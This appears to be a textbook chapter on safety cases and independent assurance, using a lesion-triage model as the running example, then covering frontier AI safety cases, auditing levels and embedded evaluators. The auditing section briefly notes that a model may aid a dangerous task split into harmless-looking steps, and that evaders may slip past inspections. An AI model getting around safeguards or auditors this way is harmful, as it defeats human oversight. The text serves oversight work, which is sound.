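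The form of the argument comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who in the 1950s analysed how people support claims that they cannot prove with certainty. Toulmin's six elements apply to the lesion model like this:

| Element | Role | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The evidence | In a test, the model marked 197 of 200 cancers as urgent |
| Claim | The conclusion | It will mark at least 95 per cent of cancers as urgent |
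| Warrant | Why the data support the claim | The test photographs were a random sample of referrals |
| Backing | Support for the warrant | A record of how the engineers drew the sample |
| Qualifier | How firmly the claim holds | With 95 per cent confidence |
| Rebuttal | When the claim might fail | Unless the patients or the cameras change |

Two ways of drawing such arguments are common, and both produce a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In *Goal Structuring Notation*, defined in SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2018), a claim is a "goal", a reasoning step is a "strategy" and an item of evidence is a "solution", and there are separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. *Claims-Arguments-Evidence* uses plainer names and fewer symbols. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra's *The future of goal-based assurance cases* describes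 it as the approach of the consultancy Adelard. The choice of notation matters less than whether each step in the tree is sound.

Kelly's method for building the tree has six steps. An engineer states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy for supporting it, explains the basis of that strategy, and writes down the subclaims that result. The engineer repeats these five steps until evidence can support each subclaim directly, then cites that evidence as the sixth step. Hawkins applies the method to an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, meaning that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, so the case has one subclaim for each. If the log omitted a hazard, such as electric shock, the pump could be dangerous even if all three subclaims were true.

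### A small case for a triage tool

Suppose family doctors send the hospital photographs of skin lesions, and the lesion model sorts the patients into an urgent and a routine queue. The top claim of the hospital's case is that sorting patients this way is acceptably safe. The *context* defines the claim's scope and terms. The claim covers adults from one city, whose doctors all use the same camera. "Acceptably safe" means that at most 5 per cent of patients with skin cancer wait more than two weeks, and that nobody waits more than six.

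| | Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | On photographs like those in the test, the model marks at least 95 per cent of cancers as urgent | The test, with 3 of 200 cancers missed |
| 2 | The photographs that doctors send are like those in the test | A comparison with last year's referrals |
| 3 | The hospital is running the model that the engineers tested | Matching hashes of the weights and settings |
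| 4 | The booking program keeps every patient in the queue that the model chose | A machine-checked proof |
| 5 | The clinics see urgent patients within two weeks and the rest within six | Last year's appointment records |

The argument is that if claims 1 to 3 are true, nearly all cancers stay out of the routine queue, and if claims 4 and 5 are true, the wait in each queue is limited. Three misses in 200 support a miss rate below about 4 per cent, which satisfies claim 1 by a small margin. Claim 5 has weaker support, because last year's records come from before the hospital had an urgent queue. If nobody had compared the photographs, claim 2 would be an *assumption*, a claim that the case relies on without evidence.

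A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim or the argument for it. Suppose the hospital starts to accept patients from a second town, where people are older on average and doctors photograph lesions with their own phones. Claim 2 is now false for these patients. Claim 1 still holds, since it concerns only photographs like those in the test, but it doesn't support any conclusion about the second town. Claims 3 and 4 also hold, because neither the hash nor the proof depends on who the patients are. Claim 5 is in doubt because there are more patients, and if the model flags 15 per cent of harmless lesions in the second town, instead of about 5 per cent as in the test, there may be more patients in the urgent queue than the clinics can see.

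The top claim has therefore lost its support for the second town, although it may still be true there. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls this kind of defeater *undercutting*, because it gives a reason to doubt the claim without showing that it is false. A *rebutting* defeater gives a reason to believe the claim is false. For example, if the hospital tested the model on 40 cancers from the second town and it missed six, that would be evidence that the model exceeds the 5 per cent limit there.

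The hospital could respond in two ways, neither of which requires repeating the proof. It could narrow the context to the first city and let dermatologists see the other patients in order of referral. It could also run a new test, which would support the limit if it included 60 cancers from the second town and the system missed none of them.

### A case that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributed the fire to leaking fuel ignited by an exposed hot pipe. The aircraft had a safety case, completed in 2005.

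Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. According to *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, the safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and said it was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the explanation that those involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so writing the case became a matter of ticking boxes.

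Thirty years of flying is weaker evidence than they supposed. By the calculation Littlewood and Strigini used for software, 30 years without a failure alone justify only an even chance of another 30 without one.

People have drawn different lessons from the accident. Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, which puts the blame on how people prepared the case. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* presents the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident, and describes a "paperwork culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it so. Both can be right, since a bad safety case may be worse than none if it leads people to stop looking for hazards.

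The best-known critic of safety cases is Nancy Leveson. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2016) pointed to major differences in how certifiers reach decisions and what evidence they require. Hawkins summarises three of Leveson's objections. Safety case writers who set out to show that a system is safe tend to seek evidence for that conclusion and overlook evidence against it (confirmation bias). They often start after the design is finished, when it is too late to change much, and they may treat the document itself as the goal.

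Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defended safety cases against this criticism. They rejected the idea that engineers only ever write the case at the end of development, but considered confirmation bias a credible risk. Hawkins's remedy is to look for challenges after each level of the tree, before starting the next. Hawkins also separates the argument about hazards from the argument for believing the evidence. A reader of the triage case could then follow the reasoning about missed cancers without reading about the qualifications of the people who labelled the photographs.

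### Recording and answering doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, agreed that confirmation bias is a natural concern, because the people who build a case are trying to support the system. Competent outside reviewers help, but they usually take part only occasionally, and mostly towards the end. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore wanted case authors to look for doubts at every step.

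They prefer each step to be *deductive*, so that if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. If a step is not deductive, the writers of the case should add a *side claim* that states the missing condition, and find evidence for it. The triage case has such a gap. Claim 4 covers patients the model assigned to a queue, but the model may return no answer for a blurred photograph. All five claims could then be true while a patient waited in neither queue. The case needs a side claim that every referral gets an answer, and the hospital could make it true by sending unanswered referrals to the urgent queue.

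Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss is:

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) ÷ (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Here P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if c is false. Strong evidence for c scores close to 1, useless evidence scores 0, and evidence against c scores below 0.

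The original test scores about 0 as evidence that the model works in the second town, because its result would have been much the same whether or not the model worked there. A new test in which the model caught all 60 cancers would score far better. The chance of that result is about 55 per cent if the model misses 1 per cent of cancers there, and about 5 per cent if it misses 5 per cent. The result therefore scores about 0.84 as evidence for the lower rate against the higher one. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating such figures, and think that rough judgements of "low", "medium" and "high" bring much of the benefit.

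Whoever writes a case should record each defeater they find and its answer, much as safety engineers keep a log of hazards. They can answer a defeater by showing that the doubt is unfounded or by changing the system or the argument. The case is finished when it is *indefeasible*, which means that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts may remain if somebody has examined them and consciously accepted them. A separate team can also write a *countercase*, which argues that the system is unsafe and needs only one strong defeater to succeed.

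A countercase would probably have helped with the Nimrod, because a team assigned to argue that the aircraft could catch fire would have had a reason to trace the fuel and the hot pipes. But a team cannot record doubts it has not thought of, and one that already considers its aircraft safe can list a dozen trivial defeaters and answer them all. Checklists may help a little. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers one drawn from publicly available assurance cases, though its usefulness to practitioners is still untested.

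Machine learning presents a deeper difficulty. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) wrote in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* that justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding of how the given system works", which nobody has of the lesion model. They were writing mainly about traditional systems such as flight controls.

Understanding also makes tests more valuable. If an observer is already 95 per cent confident that a program has no critical faults, and it then runs for n hours without failing, the observer can expect about another 10n hours without a critical failure. Without that prior confidence, the same test would give only an even chance of another n hours. This reasoning does not apply to the lesion model, because the test has already shown that it misses some cancers.

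### Putting a number on confidence

A decision-maker may still want to know how likely the argument is to be right. If each of the five subclaims in the triage case has a 95 per cent chance of being true, and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is:

0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77

Five subclaims that each look nearly certain therefore leave almost one chance in four that at least one is false. The tool might still be safe if one is false, so 77 per cent is a lower limit on confidence in the top claim, provided that the reasoning is sound. With 20 such subclaims this limit would be 36 per cent, and with 100 it would be under 1 per cent.

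Practitioners dispute this calculation for several reasons. The 95 per cent given to each subclaim is a judgement, and the subclaims may not be independent, for example if one careless team collected all the evidence. Without assuming independence, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 75 per cent, if no two are ever false together, to 95 per cent, if they are only ever false together. Multiplication also penalises detail, since an engineer who splits one claim into three and gives each 95 per cent gets a lower figure than one who gives the whole claim 95 per cent.

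Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend multiplication, along with a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend either for general use, because both give very low figures for any large case and take little account of how the argument works. They now choose a formula according to how the subclaims support the claim:

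| Relationship between subclaims | Calculation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and each builds on the ones before | Multiply the confidences | 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% |
| They are different kinds of evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | 5% × 10% = 0.5% doubt, so 99.5% confidence |
| They cover separate situations | Take a weighted average | 0.6 × 90% + 0.3 × 95% + 0.1 × 80% = 90.5% |

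In the first row, each confidence should be estimated assuming that the earlier subclaims are true. The triage case belongs in that row, so its figure stays low even with the newer method.

The other two rows need care. In the second, testing alone gives 95 per cent confidence and automatic analysis of the code gives 90. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the combined figure of 99.5 per cent by their confidence that the two methods are sufficiently different. If that confidence is 90 per cent, the result is about 90 per cent, which is lower than for testing alone. Extra evidence for a claim should not reduce confidence in it, so an assessor would do better to keep the original 95 per cent. The weighted average in the other row suits a question about a single event that will fall into one of the three situations. A hospital that expects to meet all three situations, and needs the system to cope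 with each, cannot be more than 80 per cent confident.

*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by Graydon and Holloway, found little evidence that any such technique would give practitioners trustworthy results. Proponents usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of an experiment. Graydon and Holloway altered such examples from 12 techniques and got implausible answers from all of them. In some, 19 well-supported subclaims masked one that had almost no support. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that they would check the logic and reject any case with such a subclaim before calculating anything. Whether this check would also reject a case with a merely doubtful subclaim depends on how much support the assessors require.

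Words can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby mention the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961, where people took the phrase "fair chance" to mean different things. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, whose managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers had serious doubts that nobody had quantified. They suggest using numbers to compare arguments and decide where more evidence would help most. In the triage case, claim 5 would probably benefit most from better evidence.

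### AMLAS

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method from the University of York for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages, which engineers work through alongside the development of the model. For the triage tool they would go roughly as follows:

1. The engineers describe the model's job within the wider system and decide which safety requirements fall on it. Keeping cancers out of the routine queue is the model's task, while the waiting times depend on the booking program and the clinics.
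2. They turn this into requirements for the model itself, such as marking at least 95 per cent of cancers as urgent and giving the same answer when a photograph is slightly darker.
3. They state what the data must contain, for instance enough cancers on every skin tone, and check that the photographs they have collected meet this description.
4. They train the model, record the reasons for their choices, and check it against the requirements during development.
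5. They verify it on separate photographs that played no part in its development.
6. They show that it still meets the requirements inside the hospital's system, and plan how staff will notice photographs unlike those in the test.

Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument for the safety case, and engineers may have to return to an earlier stage if they find a problem. Building the case in stages partly answers Leveson's complaint about safety cases that are started too late. Before training the model, a team that follows the third stage has to ask which patients are missing from the data.

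As Chance and colleagues describe it, AMLAS applies only to *offline supervised learning*, in which engineers train a model on labelled examples before anyone uses it. This suits the lesion model but not a system that keeps learning while in use. The safety requirements in AMLAS always concern performance and robustness, and a requirement that the hospital's assistant be honest would not fit easily under either. Even for the lesion model, the evidence of accuracy comes from a test and has the usual limits of testing.

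### Cases for advanced AI

In 2024, researchers began to adapt safety cases to *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. Many of the published examples are templates or sketches. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument: that a model cannot cause a certain harm, that other measures prevent the harm, and that the model can be trusted not to cause it.

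Goemans and colleagues wrote a template for an *inability* argument about cyberattacks. Its top claim is that deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. The subclaims are that the model would not make conventional attackers more effective in any realistic setting, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel attacks. The evidence comes mainly from tests of the model's abilities, and this kind of argument works only while those abilities are weak.

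Other proposals use different evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case by Clymer and colleagues about safeguards against misuse, which uses descriptions of likely attackers, results from *red-teaming* (attempts by testers to defeat the safeguards), and the company's plans for responding to incidents. Buhl and colleagues proposed combining tests of a model with analysis of its internals and evidence about the company's oversight. Cârlan and colleagues wanted to link claims to measurements from the running system, so that a change in the measurements would prompt a revision of the case.

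Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a fragment of the cyber case. It had only seven components, but each needed 99.3 per cent confidence for the whole to reach 95 per cent, and they doubted that anyone could be that confident in judgements about the future. One claim in the case was that a company would take a system offline within a week if it became dangerous. The company would have to detect every novel attack within a day, revise its safety case within the next five days, and shut the system down within one more day. Bloomfield and Rushby give the estimates for these steps as 48, 81 and 56 per cent, which multiply to about 22 per cent. They accept multiplication as exactly right here because each step depends on the one before.

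Barrett and colleagues made their estimates with language models instead of a panel of human experts. They argue that this makes the result easier to reproduce and the reasoning easier to inspect. That is an advantage, but a panel of models can also repeat the same mistake every time. The researchers also found that trying to estimate confidence could improve a case even when the figures were hard to defend. They recommended that people from outside the company look for defeaters.

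In the widest review so far, Lee and colleagues analysed 112 studies collected by August 2025. Most cases made conditional claims and supported them with tests, and the reviewers found three recurring weaknesses. Many cases did not define what counts as acceptable. A company might argue that its system is no worse than an existing one without showing that anyone had established that the existing one was safe. Many also did not state how good their evidence was, such as how recent or independent it was, or how much of the system's use it covered. At most a tenth of the studies linked their claims to monitoring after release.

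These conclusions involve some interpretation. Lee and colleagues sorted claims, arguments and evidence into categories, sometimes by inference when a study did not use those terms, and they acknowledge that this could introduce bias. Some of the studies dealt with structured arguments in general rather than AI.

A vague claim that a system cannot do something can hide whether the claim rests on a limit outside the model, such as a restricted set of tools, or on the model's own tendency to refuse. Their classification makes this difference clear. A proof about the surrounding software may establish an outside limit, but showing that the model tends to refuse requires evidence about its behavior, and that evidence may not apply to the next version.

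Lee and colleagues want each case to list the events that require a fresh check, because a supplier may replace a language model without notice. These events would include a new model version and permission for the scheduling agent to message patients directly, since that permission could create new hazards even if the weights stayed the same.

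## Independent evaluation and levels of assurance

Much of the evidence in a safety case comes from the company that made the system. A hospital choosing between lesion models can read each maker's test results, but it usually cannot repeat the tests, and every maker has a reason to make its own model look good.

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof described what this can do to a market, using the example of second-hand cars. Suppose half the lesion models on sale are good and worth $100,000 a year to a hospital, and half are poor and worth $20,000. A hospital that cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average, $60,000. If a good model costs $80,000 a year to build and support, its maker loses money and leaves the market. Once hospitals realise that only poor models are left, they will pay no more than $20,000.

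In *third-party assurance*, a body independent of both maker and user assesses the system. This is one way to help hospitals tell good models from poor ones, because the maker of a good model can show them a favorable assessment that the maker of a poor one cannot. But hospitals then have to judge how strict the evaluator is and find out what it examined.

### Seven classes and seven levels

The American criteria of 1985, which were built around the trusted computing base, placed each product in one of seven classes:

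| Class | What it required |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing (for products that failed to reach a higher class) |
| C1 | Users can keep others out of their files |
| C2 | Each person logs in separately, and the system records what they do |
| B1 | The system labels data by sensitivity and enforces rules about the labels |
| B2 | The rules cover the whole system, and the designers have a formal model of them |
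| B3 | The trusted computing base is small enough to analyse and test thoroughly |
| A1 | The same functions as B3, with a formal specification of the design and proof-like evidence that it fits the rules |

The steps from C1 to B1 mostly added protective features, while A1 added only better evidence. Because the scale combined features with evidence, it had no suitable class for a simple product with very strong evidence behind it, such as a device that only prevents changes to old patient records.

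The *Common Criteria*, which the United States, Canada and several European countries developed in the 1990s, separated the two. The maker writes a *security target*, which states what the product protects, against which threats and in what surroundings. It may base this on a *protection profile*, a standard set of requirements for one type of product. Evaluators then check the product against the target at one of seven levels:

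| Level | Official description | Roughly what evaluators examine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Functionally tested | Whether the product works as its documents describe |
| 2 | Structurally tested | Also an outline of the design and the developer's own tests |
| 3 | Methodically tested and checked | Also how the developer controls its work |
| 4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | Also a detailed design and some of the source code |
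| 5 | Semiformally designed and tested | Also a design in a more precise notation |
| 6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | Also a more rigorous argument that the parts of the design agree |
| 7 | Formally verified design and tested | Also mathematical proof about the design |

At a higher level, evaluators scrutinize the claims in the target more closely, but those claims can be modest. Suppose one company claims only that its records system stops staff from opening each other's files by accident, and evaluators confirm this at level 4. A competitor claims that its system withstands skilled attackers, and evaluators confirm that at level 2. A hospital has stronger evidence for the first company's claim, but the competitor's product may well be safer to connect to the internet. Evaluating the first product at level 5 would only provide more evidence that it prevents accidental access.

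### The Windows 2000 certificate

In October 2002, nine months after Bill Gates told Microsoft's staff to put security first, Windows 2000 received a level 4 certificate. This was about the highest level a mass-market product could reach, because higher levels are very expensive for developers who did not plan for them from the start.

Jonathan Shapiro, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, explained what the certificate covered in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*. The evaluators had used the Controlled Access Protection Profile, a descendant of class C2. It assumes that an organisation's users are well managed and not hostile, and it requires protection against careless or casual attempts to get round the rules. Shapiro concluded that nobody should connect a computer with only this protection to the internet. He thought the certificate confirmed long-standing criticisms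 of Windows.

He also complained that a level 4 evaluation is mostly about paperwork and reveals nothing about the quality of the software, which goes too far, since evaluators at that level run their own tests, look for vulnerabilities and read part of the source code. But he was right about the profile. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the internet through a flaw in several versions of Windows, including Windows 2000.

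The certificate also applied only to one exact version with particular settings, so customers who installed Microsoft's fix for the flaw were, strictly speaking, no longer running the evaluated product.

As far as anyone has shown, the evaluators did what the scheme required. But "level 4" was easy to advertise without mentioning the assumption that users would be friendly, so a buyer who wanted to know whether Windows 2000 suited a hospital had to read the security target.

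### Who pays the evaluator

Under the 1985 criteria, government staff evaluated products without charging the makers. An evaluation could take years, and a product might be out of date before the staff finished. Under the Common Criteria, the maker usually chooses a licensed commercial laboratory and pays it, while a national agency oversees the evaluation and issues the certificate.

This gives the laboratory a reason to be lenient. It may lose a customer immediately if it fails a product, but if it passes a bad one, people may not discover the fault for years, and may not blame the laboratory when they do. Ross Anderson complained that makers could look for the most lenient laboratory.

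Some of the best evidence on independent evaluation comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and the auditors often reported figures just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly chose a group of factories, assigned their auditors at random, paid the auditors from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

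The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. Chimney measurements are also fairly easy to repeat. A second team could likewise rerun a lesion model on the same photographs, but it would have more trouble checking an evaluator's opinion that a company takes safety seriously.

### Four levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed an assurance scale for companies that build frontier AI, such as one that might supply the language model behind the hospital's assistant. Auditors would check the company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction.

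The proposal calls for auditing the whole company, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. The hospital's assistant may be well controlled while the same company runs a less restricted model internally. The company may relax a filter or give the assistant a new tool a week after the audit. A model that refuses a dangerous request in one conversation may still help when an agent splits the task into harmless-looking steps. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the filters that the auditors tested.

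There are four *AI Assurance Levels*, or AALs:

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Can query several versions and switch filters off | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internals, with samples of training and test records | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
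| AAL-3, high | Several years | Everything, including weights and training data | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The same, with tamper-evident records and checks on the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs loose estimates with very high uncertainty. Their dates for the top two levels depend on large investments soon after the paper was written.

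At AAL-1, auditors study one system. They can read its written reasoning, see the scores it gives to possible next words, and try to make it do something dangerous. They interview a few key staff but largely trust the company's statements. A typical conclusion would be that in three weeks they found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could miss an ability that takes skill to bring out, and they would not learn of a model the company failed to mention.

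AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own tests, test the model with every safeguard removed, and check that the model they examine is the one customers use. They also compare decision records and interviews with the written policy. If the policy forbids release until a certain test is complete, for example, an AAL-2 audit could establish whether the company obeyed this rule for one release. The audit can catch negligence and selective reporting, but the auditors still assume that their samples are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

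Auditors at AAL-3 may examine any system or decision, and they watch major training runs and releases as they happen. They could detect most concealment, including a large undisclosed training run. One method is *compute accounting*, tracking what all the company's chips are doing. If 10,000 chips ran all month and the records explain the work of only 9,000, the auditors would ask what the other 1,000 were doing. They still have to assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

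AAL-4 is for companies or countries that may be trying hard to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it could one day be used to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Several independently chosen teams would make unannounced inspections, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to staff who report hidden computers. Completely new ways of evading the checks could still succeed.

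In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 to be very difficult at best, and AAL-4 infeasible. Compute accounting is technically hard, and AAL-3 calls for evidence such as proofs of training, which are still impractical for large models. Companies have tried audits on protected hardware, but only with small systems that no customer uses. AAL-3 also has institutional requirements that are not yet fully met: accredited auditors, funding from someone other than the audited company, and an oversight body that reads the full reports and can inspect the audit.

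The lower levels have weaker rules on independence. AAL-1 auditors need only make the usual disclosures about conflicts of interest. AAL-2 would require a waiting period for people who move between auditing and industry, and would prevent auditors from depending too heavily on one client, but the company being audited could still pay them. Brundage and colleagues want all frontier companies to have at least an AAL-1 audit, and the most advanced to reach AAL-2 soon, so for now auditors would mostly work for the companies they audit.

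As with the Common Criteria, a company could receive a high assurance level and still be unsafe, because auditors could be highly confident that its safeguards are poor. But companies would often get a chance to fix problems before the auditors publish, so most reports would probably be favourable.

Like the 1985 classes, the scale also combines too many factors in one number. Duration, access, scope and independence can vary separately. An auditor might have complete access to one model for a month and none to the rest of the company, which does not match any of the four levels. A buyer would learn more from a statement of each factor than from "AAL-2". Some of the contributors also work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI models and would benefit if audits became common.

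### Evaluators inside the companies

Since then, at least one AI company has begun to let outsiders work on its premises. In October 2026 Anthropic gave what it called employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools.

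*An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons for using independent evaluators. The company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can see that material and publish their conclusions. They need expertise in the ways tests can go wrong, and they should hold no shares in the company. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and was talking to others, including Hugging Face.

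Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive material. In November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that material had been redacted, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

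Readers of that report know roughly what evidence is missing, which is much better than not knowing that any is missing. But they cannot check whether it supports the conclusions, and METR noted that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement where they previously had to trust Anthropic's, which is an improvement if METR has less reason to err in Anthropic's favour.

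There is some evidence that METR will disagree with a developer in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low. However, METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only Anthropic's report would not have known that informed outsiders had this doubt.

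In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred researchers and others set out what they expected of embedded evaluators and AI companies. They said evaluators should have full editorial control and explain what access they had and on what terms. No AI company should own or govern them, or do other significant business with them, and their pay should not depend on what they find. Under these conditions, a consultancy that earns large fees from installing a company's models could not also evaluate those models. Companies should also bring in several organisations and let them report where they disagree.

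It is less clear whether a right to redact is compatible with full editorial control. A company that can remove most of the supporting facts can make a damaging conclusion look weak, even if the evaluator controls every opinion in the report. Arguably, METR had that control and Anthropic controlled only some of the facts. One safeguard would be to let a third body, such as a regulator, read the full version. Brundage and colleagues require something like this only at AAL-3.

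In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is flattering because bank examiners have legal authority, whereas an AI company gives evaluators access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

Access is also useful only to people who know how to use it. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, which may become one of Anthropic's evaluators, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

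### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
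3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and receives the reports.

The two-page accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Its layers are organised like the financial controls at banks and large companies. They have the same potential weakness, because an auditor may confirm that the controls work as designed without asking whether they are enough.

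The accord set no dates, but in December its signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance.

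A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, because the auditor's report has no due date. It is also odd that auditors will start up to a month before the companies have to adopt the standards anyone would need to judge their controls.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objected that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. On the AAL scale, anything from three weeks of queries to one model to three years with access to everything would apparently count.

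Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments, so she would profit from a rule that only accredited firms may do the work. Her objection about wording does not depend on that interest, because anyone can check whether the accord contains the definitions. The interest is more relevant to her preferred remedies, which are minimum qualifications, independent reviews of assessors' work and, where appropriate, accreditation. These could keep out incompetent assessors, but they could also keep out small research groups that are better than accountants at finding dangerous behaviour. Desai accepts that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess everything.

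The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than the public. A hospital might ask fewer questions about an AI assistant once its maker had an auditor's report, even if the report was about cyberattacks and the hospital's main concern was wrong medical advice.

### Laws, standards and certificates

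According to Mascellino, the accord leaves open the possibility that its measures will become laws or regulations. California already has a law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025. Brundage and colleagues judge that this law and New York's RAISE Act fully cover the security of companies' information, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and do not cover social harms such as addiction. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in applying its law to affect the rest of the country and other countries.

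The European Union has the most developed legal route. Before selling a high-risk AI system, its maker must put it through a *conformity assessment*, which checks that it meets the AI Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For many systems, including software that ranks job applicants, the maker can do the assessment itself. A lesion model would usually need to be assessed by a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess medical devices. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, as with a Common Criteria laboratory.

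The high-risk requirements were originally due to apply from August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in products that already need this kind of approval. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards were not ready. Without those standards, a notified body has to decide for itself what counts as accurate enough.

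Britain has started with the assessors. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the government considered certifying or accrediting them, but thought this premature while there were few agreed standards. It planned a consortium to develop a voluntary code of ethics first, then work on the skills assessors need and the information companies should give them. It also promised £11 million for new methods of assurance. This approach is slower than certification, but a certificate based on weak standards could mislead buyers much as the Windows 2000 certificate did.

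Companies can already be certified to *ISO/IEC 42001*, an international standard published in 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including whether it assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its own performance. The maker of a lesion model could hold the certificate and still sell a model that misses one cancer in ten, provided it followed suitable procedures for recording the misses and deciding what to do about them. The hospital would therefore still need the model's test results.

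### A trial of third-party assurance

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tried to assess both how an organisation builds a system and how well the system works. They call this assurance, and use "audit" for a later, more punitive check of the results. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for both, so a hospital should judge an assessment by what the assessor did more than by its name.

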